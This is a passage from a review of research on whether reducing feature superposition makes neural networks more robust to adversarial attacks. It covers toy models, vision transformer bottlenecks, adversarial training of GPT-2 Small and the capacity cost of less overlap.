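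The author also trained sparse autoencoders on this version. They needed fewer features to describe its activations but reconstructed them less accurately, and the author suggests that the features may still be entangled. Penalizing correlations between units in a separate version cut those correlations by about 40% but made the units roughly 15% more polysemantic. This is weak evidence from one small model, but it suggests that activation sparsity, correlation and polysemanticity can change independently. The author did not test adversarial robustness.

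The evidence is better for mixture-of-experts networks. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) compared toy versions with dense networks of the same total size. In one pair, a dense network with six dimensions represented ten features, while a network of three two-dimensional experts represented eight. Features could interfere within an expert but not across experts. Networks with more experts represented fewer features per dimension. Superposition helps a network reconstruct its inputs, and the dense networks did this more accurately.

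k-WTA has no such partition. Any unit can be active together with any other, and the next layer reads them all at once, so there is no structural reason for its interference to fall in the same way.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested how well a few units in each of 12 real language models could predict each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of LaTeX. A single unit in an expert often did nearly as well as many units together, while dense networks usually needed several. Models that ran a smaller share of their experts had cleaner units. The dense OLMo-7B did worse than OLMoE, which uses about a seventh as many parameters at a time.

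The comparison is probably biased toward the experts. Herbst and colleagues picked the best expert for each concept, which gave the mixture-of-experts models more candidates, and tested it only on words that the router had sent to it. They also inferred superposition from measurements of polysemanticity.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* provides the one relevant measurement for random removal. It estimates how many separate features a layer effectively carries and finds that the number falls under dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. Stochastic local winner-takes-all networks also train with random removal, so they may carry fewer features too, but nobody appears to have checked.

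Some studies have measured features in sparse networks and others have attacked the defenses, but none appears to have measured both superposition and adversarial robustness in a k-WTA network or one like it. The successful attacks therefore do not directly test whether reducing superposition makes a network more robust. Robust accuracy of 0.16% is compatible with k-WTA having reduced, increased or not changed the overlaps between features.

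## Experiments that reduce superposition itself

A few experiments directly change how much features overlap and then attack the network. Most use toy networks, where researchers know every feature and can read its direction from the weights. A result from a toy network is useful as a defense only if it carries over to networks that classify real images.

### One dimension for every class

Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which simple arithmetic gives the correct answer. Each input contains numbers between 0 and 1 that serve as evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions with one matrix and computes $k$ scores with another. When there are more classes than dimensions, the class directions have to overlap.

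A network might represent four classes in two dimensions, with directions pointing right, up, left and down. Class 3 points the opposite way to class 1, so the score of class 1 is its own evidence minus that of class 3. The score of class 2 is likewise its own evidence minus that of class 4. Suppose the evidence for classes 1 to 4 is 0.90, 0.70, 0.10 and 0. Class 1 scores 0.80 and class 2 scores 0.70, so the network correctly answers class 1. If an attacker raises the evidence for class 3 from 0.10 to 0.25, the score of class 1 falls to 0.65. The network then answers class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence.

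In general, let $v_i$ be the direction along which the network stores input number $i$, and $w_c$ the direction along which it reads the score of class $c$. To raise class $t$ relative to class $s$ under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best perturbation changes each input number in proportion to

$$\delta_i \propto v_i^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

In the four-class example, this means raising the evidence for two classes and lowering it for the other two, all by the same amount. PGD found almost the same perturbations as the formula, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with zero for random directions.

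When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget tested. Each score is then the evidence for its class multiplied by a factor common to all classes. The class with the most evidence always has the highest score, so any perturbation that changes the network's answer also changes the correct answer. In the example, the attacker would have to raise the evidence for class 2 above that for class 1, which would make class 2 the correct answer.

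The result is correct, but it depends on the network having learned the exact rule that defines the labels. No formula defines whether a photograph shows a cat. An image classifier can mislabel the photograph even if its class directions are all at right angles, because the earlier layers may already have represented the image incorrectly.

Not every overlap is harmful. Three classes at 120 degrees to one another in a plane all overlap by −0.5, so evidence for the third class lowers the scores of the first two equally and cannot change which of them is higher. An attacker needs unequal overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues make a related point with two three-class networks that use the same two dimensions. In one, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not affect the third class, and in the other it affects the third class strongly.

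### Fixed width, and one class set apart

Adding dimensions also gives a network more capacity, which might help for other reasons. To separate the two effects, Stevinson and colleagues kept the width fixed and varied the number of classes. Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 was:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

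With one class per dimension, accuracy is below 100% even though no attack succeeded in that setting. The table presumably also includes errors on clean inputs and perturbations that change the correct answer.

When the width is fixed, adding classes also means more competing classes and a smaller lead for the top class, but that cannot explain most of the drop. Six classes in two dimensions had 31.0% robust accuracy, while five classes in five dimensions had 92.0%. Ten classes in five dimensions did far better than eight in two. Crowding clearly matters in this task, although width helps too.

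In another test, training kept one class direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes left the evidence for that class unchanged, as the formula predicts, because its overlap with $w_t - w_s$ is zero. This confirms how attackers distribute their perturbation, but it doesn't make the isolated class safe. An attacker can still take an input from that class and raise a rival's score by changing the evidence for classes that overlap with the rival. The other classes also have one fewer dimension to share.

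### Wider bottlenecks in vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on real images. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this layer had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions.

For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the pixel changes pushed toward each class, and correlated this with the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original class and the target, whose scores any attack has to change. A high correlation means the attack also moves the scores of the remaining classes in the pattern the overlaps predict. For example, when one attack changed the prediction from "truck" to "car", it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

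The main text reports the correlations, and an appendix gives the accuracy under PGD at a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one:

| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

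Overlap fell to a fifth of its original level and the correlation nearly disappeared, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. Clean accuracy rose by more than 31 points over the same range. The widest bottleneck was proportionally less robust, keeping 15% of its clean accuracy under attack compared with 20% for the narrowest.

The class directions in the widest bottleneck had little overlap left to remove. They overlapped by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.11 for ten directions at equal angles to one another. If their angles were close to equal, an attacker would have had almost nothing to exploit in them, as with the three classes at 120 degrees. PGD still fooled the network on most images.

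Stevinson and colleagues also use the accuracy figures to answer another objection, that narrow networks are fragile simply because they have less capacity. Accuracy on images with ordinary corruption, such as blur, rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened, while accuracy under attack stayed low. They take this as a sign that adversarial vulnerability is not a general capacity effect. That seems right, but the low accuracy under attack also means that removing overlap from this layer is not a defense.

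The likely reason is that the bottleneck is only the last of many layers. Nothing limited how many features the twelve transformer layers before it could pack in, and an attacker can change what they pass on. Ordinary networks also have more dimensions than classes in their final representation. A ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions there for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, yet PGD reduced it to 0% accuracy in the k-WTA tests.

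A wide layer may use only a few of its dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues removed the bottleneck and increased weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. The number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation in the 384-dimensional representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Strong regularization can therefore bring the overlaps back even without a bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues do not report robust accuracy for these networks.

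The figures for the widest bottleneck fit their conclusion that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. An attacker uses whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, and superposition may be the main one in networks with narrow bottlenecks and a minor one elsewhere.

### Toy models with 100 features

Gorton and Lewis used a network that reproduces its input instead of classifying it. The input has 100 features, the hidden layer has 20 dimensions, and the output is

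$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions. A column has length about 1 if the network represents that feature and near zero if it doesn't. Adding up the squared lengths and dividing by 20, the number of dimensions, therefore gives the number of represented features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis could not directly set how many features a network packed in, so they varied how often the features appeared. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time, and the networks packed in more features when the features were rarer. They then let an attacker change the input by up to 10% of the average input's $\ell_2$ norm, and measured how much more damage this did than in a network without superposition.

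With an attack that targets one output feature at a time, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. The main results came from a gradient attack on the total reconstruction error, with a little noise added to get around zero gradients. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except that it dropped when the network arranged its features in antipodal pairs (two features pointing in opposite directions).

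Gorton and Lewis don't explain the drop, but the ReLU may be part of the reason. A perturbation moves the readings of an antipodal pair by equal amounts in opposite directions, and the ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so usually only one of the two outputs is wrong. The four-class example also used antipodal pairs, but its scores could go below zero, so it lacked this protection. The harm from an arrangement therefore depends on how the next layer processes it.

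Changing how often features occur also changes the data the network has to reproduce, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. Adversarial training provided a partial check, because it lowered both superposition and vulnerability on data with the same sparsity. In one pair of networks, the ordinary one had twice the average overlap of the adversarially trained one. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension, so something other than the amount of superposition must also have helped.

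These experiments don't give designers a method that works on photographs, because nobody can choose how often the features of natural images occur. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to intervene on superposition in real models. For ResNet-18, they could test only the reverse, whether adversarial training reduces superposition, by comparing networks trained with different amounts of it. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

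### Less overlap or fewer fragile features?

Adversarial training could reduce superposition by rearranging the same features so that they overlap less, or by dropping some of them. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, investigated both possibilities with the same toy network of 100 features and 20 dimensions.

With ordinary data, the adversarially trained networks dropped more features than the others at all four sparsity levels tested. Elimadi chose these levels because the effect appears there. When features were present at most 2% of the time, both kinds of network kept them all, and when features were present at least 30% of the time, both dropped most of them.

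In the second experiment, Elimadi made 70 of the 100 features fragile by multiplying them by 0.2, and multiplied the other 30, chosen at random, by 6.0. Adversarial training dropped exactly the fragile 70 at every sparsity level. The network without adversarial training kept all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels.

The experiment's design made this exact match likely. The attack budget was again 10% of the average input's length. When features are present 10% of the time, about three strong ones are active at once, which puts the budget at roughly 0.95. A fragile feature is never larger than 0.2, so the budget is several times what an attacker needs to overwrite one. Dropping the fragile features also reduced the network's performance very little, since all 70 together account for about 0.3% of the input's squared length.

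Real fragile features may be much more useful than that. Image classifiers appear to rely on faint patterns that predict the label well on clean images, and a network that doesn't use them loses accuracy. In the tests of k-WTA, adversarial training lowered a ReLU network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine points, though discarded features may not account for all of that loss.

Elimadi sees less superposition as a consequence of dropping features. The numbers support this, because the 30 remaining features must share 20 dimensions, and the network became more robust even though they still overlapped. The remaining features also tended toward antipodal pairs, so their arrangement may have contributed to the robustness.

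To separate the two explanations, suppose the network has 100 dimensions, so that each feature has its own and none interfere. An attacker with a budget of 0.95 can still overwrite any of the fragile features directly. In this data, removing overlap would protect the strong features from interference but would not help the fragile ones. In Stevinson and colleagues' classification task, by contrast, all classes are equally strong, and removing overlap eliminates every adversarial example.

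Overlap and fragile features can each make a network vulnerable, and nobody has measured how much each contributes in a real network. A wider layer or a better arrangement of features should help, without any loss of information, if overlap is the main problem. If the main problem is fragile features, the network has to stop using them, which adversarial training already makes it do.

### What adversarial training does to larger networks

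*Superposition as Lossy Compression* found that adversarial training can raise or lower the estimated number of features in larger networks, depending on the network and the task. If it worked mainly by discarding features, the number should fall in these networks too. The number rose by up to 100% on two-class problems and fell by up to 60% on ten-class problems. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. Narrowing the network to a quarter of its width removed the increase in the late layers.

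One interpretation in the paper is that networks with spare capacity add defensive features, while those with little have to prune them. But the estimate measures how evenly activity is spread over the features of a sparse autoencoder, not how much their directions overlap. Two features with equal shares of the activity count as 2.0, and a split of 90 to 10 counts as 1.4, so the estimate can rise without any new feature or additional overlap.

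Results on a language model were closer to those on the toy networks. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), Elimadi continued training OpenAI's GPT-2 Small with and without adversarial examples. The attack changed the vectors that represent each word or word fragment, not the text itself. A ten-step attack raised prediction error by 0.36 in the adversarially trained model and by 1.64 in the other.

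On a task that asks who received something in a sentence, both versions were right more than 99% of the time, but the robust version activated 26% fewer features at the relevant words (1,196 versus 1,612). The robust version did worse on a task in which the model has to continue a phrase with a later year than the one given, where the score fell from 0.67 to 0.44. It may have discarded features that this task needs, but the experiment doesn't show which ones.

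All these studies use adversarial training and measure how the features change. They leave open whether a network trained to have less overlap between features, without adversarial examples, would be more robust. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* lists that experiment as future work. One version would use an activation function designed to discourage superposition and measure how robustness changes.

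### Training larger networks for less overlap

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a larger network for less overlap throughout its layers and then tested it with adaptive attacks. Several methods could be used to train such a network.

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) describe the most practical of these experiments in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. They replace each unit in a partly trained network with two or four smaller ones and divide the original unit's inputs among them. They then remove the weakest connections until the network has as many non-zero weights as before, and continue training. Features that shared one unit can now use separate ones.

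In one test, a network with eight units recognised eight combinations of four inputs each with 78.7% accuracy. Doubling the number of units raised accuracy to 99.4% when the inputs of each combination were kept together, and to 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random. Accuracy also rose on several sets of photographs, and the gains were largest in networks with very few units.

Kong and colleagues report that the units' weights overlapped less after the split. This partly follows from the design, because units with no inputs in common always have weights at right angles. Accuracy was measured on ordinary inputs, so the results show that less interference can make a network more accurate, but not that it makes the network resist attack. The method does show that Gorton and Lewis's obstacle may not be permanent. Attacking the networks before and after the split would be an easy first test,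 since they don't have k-WTA's jumps and ordinary PGD should get a usable gradient.

Another approach adds a penalty on overlap during training. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applied one to a dictionary of features while fine-tuning a two-billion-parameter language model. Strengthening the penalty steadily reduced the overlap without significantly worsening performance on the task. Without the penalty, the features did not become orthogonal. The purpose was to let researchers change one feature without disturbing others. To improve robustness, the penalty would have to affect the directions that the network itself computes with, because an attacker can ignore a dictionary that only describes them.

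*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a unit that responds to several unrelated things, such as dogs and violins, into subunits that each respond mainly to one. It divides the original weights among the subunits so that their values always add up to the original value, and the network then uses that sum. The units become easier to interpret while the network's output stays exactly the same for every input, which suggests that the interpretability of individual units may have little to do with vulnerability.

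The network with the split units must therefore have the same adversarial examples as the original, and the same robust accuracy. Making units more monosemantic gives no protection when the next step adds them back together, so a defense would have to change how later layers combine the features.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reports that monosemantic features make image classifiers more robust to deliberately wrong training labels. With 90% of the labels wrong, features from a sparse autoencoder raised accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet from 34.4% to 45.9%. With correct labels, these features lowered accuracy slightly, from 66.8% to 66.2%. The gains don't show that monosemantic features defend against adversarial examples, because wrong training labels are a different problem from an attacker who searches for the worst change to a test image.

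### The cost in capacity

Gorton and Lewis expect a trade-off between robustness and the benefit of superposition, which lets a network behave like a much larger one in which few units are active. If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a robust network has to give up that benefit.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that computing new features takes more units than representing them, but still far fewer than one per feature. In one family of tasks, the network must report whether both inputs are on in each of $n$ chosen pairs. At a fixed depth and numerical precision, this requires a width of at least order $\sqrt{n \log n}$, and a known design achieves it with order $\sqrt{n}\,\log n$. Ignoring constant factors, a million such outputs need between 4,000 and 20,000 units, compared with a million if each output had its own.

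Reducing overlap even partly also requires many more parameters. In a layer with $m$ dimensions, randomly chosen feature directions have a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{m}$. Halving that overlap requires four times the width, which gives the weight matrix between two such layers 16 times as many entries. Kong and colleagues avoid that growth by keeping most entries at zero, but they tested this only on small networks.
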